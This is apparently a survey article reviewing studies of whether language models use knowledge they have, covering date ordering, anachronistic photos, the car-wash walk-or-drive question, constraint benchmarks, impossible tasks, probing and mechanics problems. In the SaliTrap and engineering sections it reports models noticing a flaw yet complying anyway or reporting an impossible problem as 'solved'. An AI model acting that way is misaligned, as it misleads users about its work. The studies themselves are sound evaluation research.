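A reasoning trace removes most of the difficulty when a model is asked directly to put events in order. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman first checked that a model knew the year of each item, and then asked it to sort the items by date. GPT-4.1 put two twentieth-century events in order every time, but it got lists of five exactly right in only 45% of trials, lists of ten in 10%, and lists of twenty never. Its errors were mostly a few events out of place in an otherwise sensible order. By 2025, GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking could sort lists of up to 43 US presidents without any mistakes.

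Extended thinking helped even more when the task was to select items by a remembered fact. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to pick out the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia and sort them, it chose exactly the right set in 2 of 100 trials without extended thinking and in 98 with it. Thinking adds no new facts, so the model must already have known the birthplaces.

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman then had GPT-4.1 judge whether events were chronologically possible, without letting it explain its answers. Some statements described events that became possible only after a single date, such as a president flying in an airplane while in office. The researchers dropped doubtful cases from the years between an invention and its first recorded use in the White House. They report accuracy of 95.0% to 99.8% on these statements, but their detailed results show 98.2% to 99.8% when the model judged 6 or 20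 statements at once and 90.8% to 95.0% when it judged 10. The figures for batches of 10 are identical to those from a different experiment in the same article, so they may be a copying error. The anachronisms that GPT-4.1 missed included Barack Obama and George W. Bush using generative AI as president.

Performance fell when the question was whether all the presidents in a group were alive at the same time. George Washington, John Adams and Thomas Jefferson were, because the latest birth (Jefferson's, in 1743) came before the earliest death (Washington's, in 1799). With four presidents, the model has to recall eight dates and find the latest birth and the earliest death. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy when it judged six groups at a time.

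| Presidents in each group | Half the groups overlapped | All overlapped | None overlapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 79.7% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 85.4% | 62.4% | 95.5% |

The article defines its labels in two conflicting ways, and the table uses the one that fits the scores. On that reading, adding people made GPT-4.1 reject real overlaps but did not make it more likely to accept impossible ones. In ordinary use, someone who wrote about four presidents living at the same time would sometimes get a mistaken correction. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman tested only GPT-4.1 on these questions, but reasoning helped on the sorting tasks, which suggests that it would help here too.

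### Modern objects in old photographs

Spotting an anachronism in a picture takes an extra step, because the model has to recognize the object before it can recall when people began using it. For *AnachroBench*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted modern objects such as drones, helicopters and traffic cones into 1,600 photographs from 1870 to 1929. They asked 18 models whether the object was in the picture and, separately, whether the scene fitted the stated country and period. Among pictures in which a model had detected the anachronistic object, GPT-4o correctly rejected 73.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 80.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro rejected 92.2% and 91.1%. People rejected 88.9%. The four models accepted 84% to 99.6% of pictures with an inserted object that suited the period, so they weren't simply rejecting every edited picture.

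Park and colleagues then chose 84 especially hard pairs of original and edited photographs. Six models had all recognized the object in these pairs and accepted the original photograph, but at least four of them had also accepted the edited one. Adding a note with the object's name and the period when it was invented or came into wide use had very uneven effects. The scores below count a pair as correct only if the model judged both photographs correctly.

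| Model | Without the note | With the note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 7.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| CogVLM2-19B | 4.8% | 1.2% |

Park and colleagues warn that the result does not show whether GPT-4o lacked knowledge or failed to select the right evidence. The note supplies a date that the model may not have known, and it also directs attention to one object in a crowded scene. Asking GPT-4o separately when traffic cones came into use would show whether it knew the date, and a note that named the object without giving a date would show how much directing attention helps.

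Some evidence supports the attention explanation. When Park and colleagues asked the six models to state their evidence on the same 84 edited pictures, the models mentioned the inserted object in 165 of 175 correct responses but in only 28 of 329 incorrect ones. They had all recognized the object when asked directly, yet they usually left it out when they judged the whole scene. The last two models in the table have a different problem, because they did not reach the right conclusion even with the relevant date. Llama-3.2-11B sometimes noted the inconsistency and still answered that the scene fitted the period.

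### Slips of a year, and contradictions in the sources

A model can also have both dates in front of it and get the subtraction wrong. In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,000 explanations that eleven models wrote while fact-checking Chinese news claims, and found 4,891 of them flawed. One example of a logical inconsistency dates Cristiano Ronaldo's time at Real Madrid to 2009–2018 and then counts it as eight years. Both years are right, but the difference is nine. Bad subtraction was a minor cause of poor fact-checks in these models, since logical inconsistencies of every kind made up only 314 of the flawed explanations, compared with 1,703 in which the model had fabricated its grounds.

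The sources that models learn from also contain contradictory dates. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) used a language model with a search tool to check 700 random facts from English Wikipedia. They confirmed by hand that 23 (3.3%) contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia, and the true share may be higher because the tool can miss contradictions. In a larger collection of 331 contradictory facts, 54.7% of the contradictions were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date.

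The age rule is of little use against a one-year error, since its own answer can be off by one, but it does better with larger errors. François de Bourbon-Montpensier, born in 1492, received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dated the title's creation to 1492, which would have made him a duke in the year of his birth. A newborn can inherit a title, so the arithmetic doesn't prove an error, but it gives an editor a good reason to check the date.

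### When the model has the wrong year

For living people, an age check also depends on today's date. Suppose that in December 2026 a user writes that her father is 58 and fought in the Falklands War of 1982. He was born around 1968, so he was about 14 during the war, and the claim can't be right. A model that assumes the year is 2022 would calculate that he was born around 1964 and was about 18 during the war, so it would find nothing wrong. Any error in the current year shifts every birth year calculated from a current age by the same amount.

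Stating the date in the prompt may not fully fix this. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the current year directly and also inferred it from verb tense. A model that continues "In 1960 there" with "was" treats 1960 as past, and the first year for which it favours the present or future tense is its implied current year. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ends in December 2023, that year was 2022. Telling models that it was some other year changed the year they stated in 94.6% of cases but the year implied by their verbs in only 1.7%. The experiments did not test ages, so it is uncertain which of the two years a model would use for the soldier.

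Wallat and colleagues found a related weakness in models from 2024 and earlier. They took questions that ended in a year, such as "in 2019", and changed only that part to a phrase like "5 years ago". The six models lost between 28% and 50% of the answers they had previously got right, with GPT-4's score falling from 43.3% to 30.5%. These losses come close to being failures to use known facts, since every model could say what year it had been five years ago and had answered the same questions correctly when given the year.

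### Noticing an anachronism that nobody asked about

Someone who asks whether four presidents were alive at the same time, or whether a scene fits 1905, has already done the first of the five steps for the model. High scores on anachronism tests may therefore greatly overstate how many false dates a model would catch in everyday work. Park and colleagues say that AnachroBench does not measure how often models fail when they write freely.

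A language model can easily fail to use a date in a question when the user is asking about something else. In one example from Wallat and colleagues, Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, correctly named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992. It gave the same name when they changed the year to 1995, 2010 or 1970.

A fairer test could use the presidents. A tester would take the statements that a model judges correctly and put each one into an ordinary request, such as polishing a paragraph in which John Quincy Adams, who left office in 1829, poses for a photograph in the White House. The tester would then compare how often the model objects to these paragraphs with how often it objects to matching paragraphs about presidents who could have posed for one. Questions with a false premise that the model can detect only by joining two facts are a step toward this test, because the user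 asks about something other than the error.

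## Physical limits and unstated preconditions

In February 2026, a Mastodon post showed four chat assistants answering a user who wanted to wash their car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking. But the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned, and walking leaves it at home. Checking this takes one short inference from common knowledge. It is difficult because the user asks only about the trip, so the model has to infer without prompting that the plan depends on where the car is.

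Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company that gives developers access to them. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasons. Eleven chose "drive", the correct answer, on the first attempt. Over ten further attempts, five models chose it every time and 33 never did. Models that chose "walk" typically reasoned that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. In Jo (2026), *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered a similar question incorrectly in all 20 trials. Of 10,000 people given the same two options as the 53 models, 71.5% chose "drive" and the rest wrongly chose "walk".

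Some models came close to the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense for someone who had to take the car into the wash anyway, but then recommended walking. Others gave the right answer for an irrelevant reason. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, first chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. In the next ten attempts, it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

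### How distance competes with the need for the car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly the distance affects the answer. They took seven open-weight models and did not let them write anything. Instead, they put a marker for the final answer after the prompt and read off the probability that the model gave to each of two words:

*s* = log *p*(WALK) − log *p*(DRIVE)

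A positive score means the model favours walking, and each extra point multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7. When the car wash was 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question.

Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in the car-wash question and in a question about going for coffee. Distance should decide how to go for coffee, but it should not affect the car-wash answer. A model that treated the car's presence as a strict requirement would therefore have the same negative score at every distance. None of the seven models did this, and their car-wash scores started lower than their coffee scores but fell with distance in much the same way. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97.

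| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it favours driving to the car wash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B still favoured walking when the car wash was a kilometre away. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but its scores changed with distance as the other models' did. It barely preferred walking even for a coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to give the right answer. In all seven models, the need for the car made driving more likely but did not cancel the effect of distance.

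The shift is only roughly constant. Qwen3-8B's two curves are 4.9 points apart on average, but 8.8 points apart at 10 metres. A sloping curve also does not always cause mistakes. When Li and colleagues varied other cues, such as the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, most models chose correctly at every value because the constraint shifted the whole curve far enough.

One of the two replications has a doubtful answer key. The question is whether to walk or drive to a tyre shop with a flat tyre, and the correct answer is given as "drive", although the same article elsewhere gives driving on a flat tyre as an example of a violated precondition.

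These scores also measure a model's immediate leaning, which may differ from the answer a user would see. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in every wording of the car-wash question by these scores, but when it had to give reasons in Wunderlich's test, it chose "drive" only once in ten attempts.

### Why the right answer can be misleading

Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to find out how widespread the problem is. Its 500 prompts cover everyday choices such as where to buy something or how to move it. In the central 142 prompts, an obvious cue favours one option, but an unstated requirement rules it out. The cue may be a short distance, a low price, a quick method or a name that sounds right for the job. Fourteen models, the newest of them from early 2026, answered these prompts correctly 84.2% of the time on average. As in the distance experiment, models were more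 accurate when the cue was weaker. In 19 scenarios written with three strengths of cue, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest to 84.3% with the weakest.

But a model that tends to recommend driving for any trip can answer "drive" without considering the car. To find out whether the model considered it, a tester has to remove the need to bring the car and see whether the answer changes. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk there. When Li and colleagues rewrote the HOB prompts in this way, average accuracy fell to 73.9%, which suggested that some of the earlier right answers had come from a general preference for the more cautious option. The rewrites changed too many other details for HOB to settle the question. One version of the car-wash prompt mentions a road trip the next day, while the other mentions a friend's birthday.

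CORE-100 fixes this with 100 pairs of prompts that differ by only a few words. In one pair, the only change is from a couch to a lamp. Li and colleagues call the version with the requirement Active and the version without it Removed. Five people judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version, and the edit reversed that action. A model is selective if it changes its answer too:

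*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

Here *p*<sub>A</sub> is how often the model picks the option that respects the constraint when the constraint applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> is how often it picks the same option when the constraint doesn't apply. Suppose a model answers each version of the car-wash question seven times. It answers "drive" all seven times when the user wants the car washed, so *p*<sub>A</sub> is 1. It answers "drive" three times when the user wants a gift card, so *p*<sub>R</sub> is 3/7, or about 0.43. Its selectivity on this pair is 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. A model that always answers "drive" would get full marks on the washing question alone, but its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as that of a model that always answers "walk".

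Li and colleagues ran ten models on CORE-100 in July 2026. Each model chose between two labelled options, and a simple program read the choice.

| Model | *p*<sub>A</sub> | *p*<sub>R</sub> | Selectivity | *p*<sub>A</sub> on presence scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
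| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |

All ten models applied a constraint that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real constraint, but it chose the cautious option in 18% of the cases that didn't call for it, so it ranks first on *p*<sub>A</sub> but fourth on selectivity.

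Nine of the ten models scored below the human raters, but the gap is uncertain for the better models. The 95% confidence intervals of DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 include the human score of 0.867. The human score is also inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep. The best models of mid-2026 were therefore about as selective as people on these questions.

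Selectivity weights the two errors equally, though they often aren't equally bad. Driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little petrol, but walking to the car wash leaves the car at home. A user might reasonably prefer a model that favours driving. But that bias can't replace checking the precondition, because it helps only when the cautious option happens to be right.

### Things that have to be there

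The table below gives averages across models on prompts where the requirement applied. Its last column covers the 16 scenarios with a presence constraint, in which some object has to be at the destination. Presence constraints were the hardest kind in both benchmarks.

| Unstated requirement | Example | HOB accuracy | *p*<sub>A</sub> in CORE-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% | 0.73 |
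| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 0.92 |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% | 1.00 |
| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% | 1.00 |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 1.00 |

When the CORE-100 user wanted new tyres fitted at a shop across the street, the models said "drive" only 46% of the time on average. The short distance may explain part of the difficulty, since short distances also misled models more than low prices or quick methods did in HOB. The models applied constraints that were absent about as often in presence scenarios as in the others, so they weren't simply more willing to say "walk" in general.

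Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the Active versions of the presence scenarios. The original question had been circulating for five months by then, and training on discussions of it may have helped. Li and colleagues did not test later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

CORE-100 doesn't separately test whether models know the relevant facts, so it can't strictly distinguish unused knowledge from missing knowledge. However, all of these models very likely know that a tyre shop needs the car. Adding a clause that stated the requirement helped most where models had failed to account for it. For example, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was 16 percentage points higher with such a clause than with an irrelevant one of similar length.

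### Impossible tasks full of numbers

The car-wash question contains one distracting number. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote tasks with six on average. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, consists of 1,145 requests in Chinese for help with something that can't work. One user plans to move 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel and gives the distance, the walking speed, the load per trip and the price per trip. He asks how many trips he needs and what they will cost, but the sand would run out of the bottom of the funnel. There are four types of trap:

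| Type | Items | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing prerequisite | 195 | Carrying sand in an open funnel |
| Environmental mismatch | 164 | Navigating by compass in a very strong magnetic field |
| Temporal or physiological violation | 301 | Studying in two days' time to raise the mark of an exam already taken |
| Rule mismatch | 485 | Paying at a supermarket with tokens from an amusement park |

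A judge model gives each reply one of five labels:

- **Strict Pass:** the reply identifies the problem at once and leaves out the pointless calculation.
- **Sycophantic Compliance:** it identifies the problem early but does the task anyway.
- **CoT Hijacked:** it gets absorbed in the numbers and notices the problem late. CoT stands for chain of thought, another term for a reasoning trace.
- **Hard Fail:** it never raises the problem.
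- **Refusal:** it declines without showing that it understands why.

Only a Strict Pass counts as avoiding the trap. Twelve models avoided between 8.8% (MiniMax-M2.7) and 54.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the traps. Fewer models avoided the trap when a task contained more numbers.

These scores do not show the large difference between noticing a problem and acting on it. The first two labels together show how often a model noticed the trap early.

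| Model | Noticed and declined | Noticed early and complied | Noticed early in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 67.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 32.6% |

GLM-5.1 avoided half as many traps as Claude Opus 4.7, although it detected slightly more traps early. Its problem was almost entirely with the last of the five steps in an implication check. MiniMax-M2.7 mostly failed before that step, because it detected only a third of the traps early.

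Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of the cases where it recognized the trap, but this figure excludes cases where it recognized the trap and declined. Of all the traps each model noticed early, GLM-5.1 complied with 62% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 20%.

The low scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues repeatedly rewrote their tasks to hide the problem better and kept versions that at least one of four strong models failed. All four (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7) are also among the twelve in the results. SaliTrap has no matching feasible tasks, such as moving the sand in a bucket, so it also can't measure how often models wrongly object to a task that would work.

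The labels may also be too strict for some tasks. The customer with the amusement-park tokens wants 280 yuan of goods and has a 30-yuan discount. A good assistant might say that the supermarket won't take tokens and that the bill comes to 250 yuan in ordinary money. A judge could label that reply as compliance.

### Asking for the fact on its own

Wu and colleagues then tested whether models that failed had the relevant knowledge. For each reply labelled Sycophantic Compliance from four models, they prompted the model again in three ways. The first added a hint that the task might be impossible. The second told the model that the task was a trap. The third dropped the task and asked only about the underlying fact, such as whether a funnel can hold loose sand. A case counted as recovered if the new reply was a Strict Pass.

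| Cases recovered with | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hint | 60.1% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| A warning that the task was a trap | 95.5% | 90.4% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| The fact alone | 94.1% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

All four models recovered more than 90% of the cases when asked about the fact alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but the distracting details suppress it.

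The experiment can't support such a broad conclusion, because it repeated only the cases in which the model had already pointed out the problem. A model that has just written that sand will run out of a funnel obviously knows it. Missing knowledge would show up mainly among the Hard Fails, where the model never mentioned the problem, and the experiment did not include those.

The question about the fact was also rather leading. It presented a statement about the impossible premise and asked whether it was physically feasible. The test included no feasible statements, so it would not have caught a model that called everything infeasible. To calculate an unused-knowledge rate, a tester would have to add feasible statements and ask about the facts behind all 1,145 tasks.

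### Looking for the constraint inside the network

Researchers can also look inside a model to find out whether it has the relevant knowledge. Each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for every token in the prompt. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on the numbers from one layer, that uses a weighted sum of them to choose between two labels. If a probe can correctly predict from these numbers whether the car has to be at the destination, the network holds that information in some form, though it may not use it.

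Activation patching tests whether the numbers a model computes at a certain layer affect its answer. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves these numbers. The researcher then runs it on a second prompt, replaces that layer's numbers with the saved ones, and sees whether the answer changes.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), three of the researchers behind HOB, used both methods on two open-weight models in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. They trained probes to tell Active prompts from Removed ones. The best probe was right 94.5% of the time on Qwen3-14B and 88.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 50% for guessing.

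For the patching, Li and colleagues recorded the model's activations on a prompt that stated the constraint and inserted them while the model processed the version that left it unstated. They measured the effect in nats, as with the walk-or-drive scores. In Qwen3-14B, the patch moved the answer 6.4 nats towards the correct option, multiplying its odds by about 590. In GPT-OSS-20B, it made almost no difference (−0.07 nats). Li and colleagues conclude that both models contain the constraint but don't reliably pass it on to the part that makes the decision, which they call a routing problem.

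The probe results are weaker evidence than they look because Active and Removed prompts differ in wording as well as in the constraint, and a probe could use either difference. The routing study uses scenarios from HOB under the name CORE100. Its data came from commercial models in May 2026, before the carefully matched pairs also called CORE100 existed. Of 100 HOB pairs that the researchers later audited, only four met the standard for those matched pairs. A probe could therefore do well by detecting words that suggest collecting or buying something, without detecting where the car has to be.

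Li and colleagues kept all versions of a scenario out of the training data when they tested the probe on it. This prevents the probe from memorizing particular scenarios, but it could still rely on wording patterns that many scenarios share. In GPT-OSS-20B, which has 24 layers, the probe was already 82% accurate at layer 2 and 87.5% accurate at layer 4. That seems early for a network to represent what a plan requires, and it fits better with the probe detecting wording. Training a similar classifier on only the words of the prompts would show how much of the accuracy depends on the network.

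The evidence for poor routing has the same weakness. Li and colleagues found that the strength of the probe's signal correlated only weakly with how strongly the model favoured the right answer (0.125 in Qwen3-14B and 0.224 in GPT-OSS-20B). This could happen because the network represented the constraint but didn't use it, or because the probe was detecting wording that had no bearing on the decision.

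Patching avoids part of the problem because it changes the answer directly. But the inserted numbers came from a prompt that spelled out the constraint. The result therefore shows that Qwen3-14B can act on a stated constraint, but not that it had worked out the unstated constraint in the original prompt.

One result is evidence against the possibility that the patch copied over a finished answer. When Li and colleagues applied the same kind of patch to Removed prompts, where the other option is correct, the answer moved by only 0.84 nats. A copied answer should have moved it much further.

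The failure in GPT-OSS-20B is just as hard to interpret. Before the patch, the model favoured the right answer by only 0.49 nats in Active prompts and 0.05 in Removed ones, so there was hardly any preference for the patch to change. GPT-OSS-20B normally writes a reasoning trace before it answers, so it may not have settled on an answer when the researchers measured its preference.

### When the grader knows the constraint

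The routing study also sorted 14 models by their answers. Models that did worse on Removed prompts counted as applying constraints too readily. Unlike the probes and patches, this sorting depended on a single judge model, Qwen3-32B.

*The Model Says Walk* describes a later audit on CORE-100 in which GPT-5.4 graded 480 answers whose correct grades were already known. When the instructions mentioned the constraint from the Active version, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed prompts as wrong because it enforced a constraint that no longer applied. When the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, it graded all 480 correctly.

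The routing study's grades were not necessarily as bad, because the judge in HOB was told when the constraint had been removed. Two people who regraded some of those replies agreed with the judge on 87% and 75% of the Removed items. That still leaves a good deal of error in the half of the data that distinguishes a selective model from a cautious one.

Some of the study's groupings also do not match the later results. It classed GPT-5.4 as balanced, but on CORE-100, which used no judge, that model applied absent constraints in 31% of trials, more than any other model except Llama 4 Scout. The items and answer formats also differed, so the judge may not fully explain the mismatch. A table from an extra experiment on reasoning length lists an accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6, which is impossible and suggests an error in scoring or reporting.

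### Loads and speeds beyond the limit

Whether a car has to be at a car wash is a yes-or-no question, but many physical limits are quantities, such as the greatest load a beam can carry. A model has to calculate these limits before it can tell that a plan exceeds them.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair had a solution, and the other described a state that can't exist. Every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". One pair concerned a beam on a bed that can push the beam up but can't hold it down. Under the stated loads, the left end must rise by 3.49 millimetres. In the impossible version, a gauge shows that it sank by 2.84 millimetres. Four models dealt with this in four different ways:

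| Model | Response to the gauge reading | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6-Astra | Calculated the rise and said that the reading contradicted it | Cannot solve |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Said that the reading was inconsistent, set it aside and solved the corrected problem | Solved |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down | Solved |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Built its whole answer on the reading | Solved |

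Fable's response was typical of the better models' mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. They pointed out the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 they then solved a corrected problem and reported the original as solved. A program that read only the status would miss the warning in the explanation.

A second study by the same researchers is the best available test of quantitative limits, because it also measures whether each model can calculate the limit. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, used beams that collapse under too much load and turbine disks that burst at too high a speed. They set each load or speed at a chosen margin from the limit:

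*m* = *d*/*c* − 1

where *d* is the load or speed in the problem and *c* is the calculated limit. In one problem, the beam collapses at 1.701 times a reference load, and the problem applies 2.211 times that load. The margin is 2.211/1.701 − 1, or about 30% beyond collapse.

The design closely matches the three-part test. A separate question asks the model to calculate the limit, the full engineering problem serves as the use prompt, and matching problems below the limit reveal false alarms. These are results for eight of the twelve models, from October 2026:

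| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Sound problems rejected (of 38) | Limits calculated precisely enough (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
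| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

The first three models rejected every impossible problem and none of the sound ones. On a finer set, with margins as small as 0.01%, they missed only one impossible problem between them and again rejected no sound ones. GPT-6-Luna rejected most of the impossible beams, but it also rejected almost half of the sound problems, so its high score on beams is weak evidence that it can tell impossible problems from sound ones.

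Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most two of the 20 impossible beams. Gemini gave no answer for six of them, which count as failures to reject, but all three models accepted some beams loaded at least 10% beyond collapse. Poor calculation can't explain that, because each model's typical error in calculating a limit was at most 0.014%, hundreds of times smaller than a 10% overload.

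To test the models' judgment directly, Yang and Wang wrote 40 new beam problems and 40 new disk problems, half of them impossible. When they asked only whether the structure could reach the stated load or speed, Opus 5 rejected every impossible beam and disk, and Gemini, tested only on beams, rejected every impossible beam. Neither rejected any sound designs. Yet each accepted some of these impossible designs when the prompt asked for a full set of engineering results. This is good evidence that the models had knowledge they did not use, since each could calculate the limit and recognize a violation when asked about it.

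However, the models sometimes identified the violation. Yang and Wang examined 74 replies in which these three models had accepted an impossible problem in the main set. In 27, the model wrote that the load or speed was too high, or gave a limit below it, but still ended with "solved". In another 29, the answers fitted an altered version of the problem, usually one with a stronger beam. The remaining 18 showed no sign of a check.

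The format of the beam problems probably made the models less likely to reject impossible beams. Each problem asked for four quantities but required a single status for all of them, and three of the four still have valid answers for a beam loaded beyond collapse. The problems also left unstated which section applies at the middle support, and all but six of the impossible beams become possible if the model assumes the stronger one. But of the six that remain impossible even then, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected only one, and Opus 4.8 rejected none.

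## False assumptions inside questions and requests

The engineering problems presupposed that the beam could carry its load. Everyday questions contain presuppositions like this too. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of Peter, who wrongly believes that France has a king and asks Mary how old the king is. If Mary answers "65", Peter will reasonably conclude that she thinks France has a king, even though she hasn't said so.

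The false assumption goes unchecked because the question asks about something else. Peter wants an age, so Mary searches her memory for an age. Answering "no" does not always correct the assumption either. The AfD, a German far-right party, favours permanent border controls between EU countries, but Lachenmaier and colleagues asked models whether voters resented the fact that it opposes them. "Yes, voters resented it" and "no, they didn't mind" both accept the mistake. To correct it, the model has to address the party's position instead of answering the question.

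Accepting an assumption is usually sensible. If a colleague says she has to take her dog to the vet, nobody asks her to prove she has a dog. Linguists call this accommodation, and it depends on plausibility. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) points out that people would be slower to accept that she has a penguin. It also cites experiments in which people processed presupposed content faster and less thoroughly than asserted content.

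Models have a similar weakness. In *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2025), GPT-4 put 216 false claims into five kinds of question for a benchmark called EchoMist. The questions asked whether the claim was true, stated it as fact, told a personal story around it, gave supporting context or only presupposed it. The last kind, such as "How far from a 5G mast should I live to avoid the radiation?", was the hardest, and models reinforced the false claim in about 60% of their replies to these questions.

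### One claim at five strengths

A user's question or request can also assume a claim more or less strongly. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi, 2023) introduced a scale of five strengths, which *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) later applied to reasoning models. The table shows the scale with shortened versions of the second paper's example about the Great Sphinx, which actually stands west of the Nile. The last column gives the range across six models, all using reasoning.

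| Strength | What the user writes | False claims the models rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | Is the Great Sphinx east of the Nile? | 79–85% |
| Mild | I gather the Sphinx is east of the Nile. Can you tell me more? | 69–79% |
| Unequivocal | Everyone accepts that the Sphinx is east of the Nile. What is the evidence? | 63–76% |
| Writing request | Credible sources put the Sphinx east of the Nile. Could you help me write an article confirming it? | 50–70% |
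| Writing demand | Write a full report confirming that the Sphinx is east of the Nile. | 30–63% |

Sathyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-OSS 20B, two sizes of Qwen 3, GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on about 13,000 claims. Most of the claims came from a game in which players try to fool each other with claims about Wikipedia articles, and the rest were health and science claims that experts had checked. Each model was tested with reasoning on and with it off or at a minimum. The commercial models were run in December 2025 and January 2026. A judge model decided whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. For a false claim, only disagreement counted as correct.

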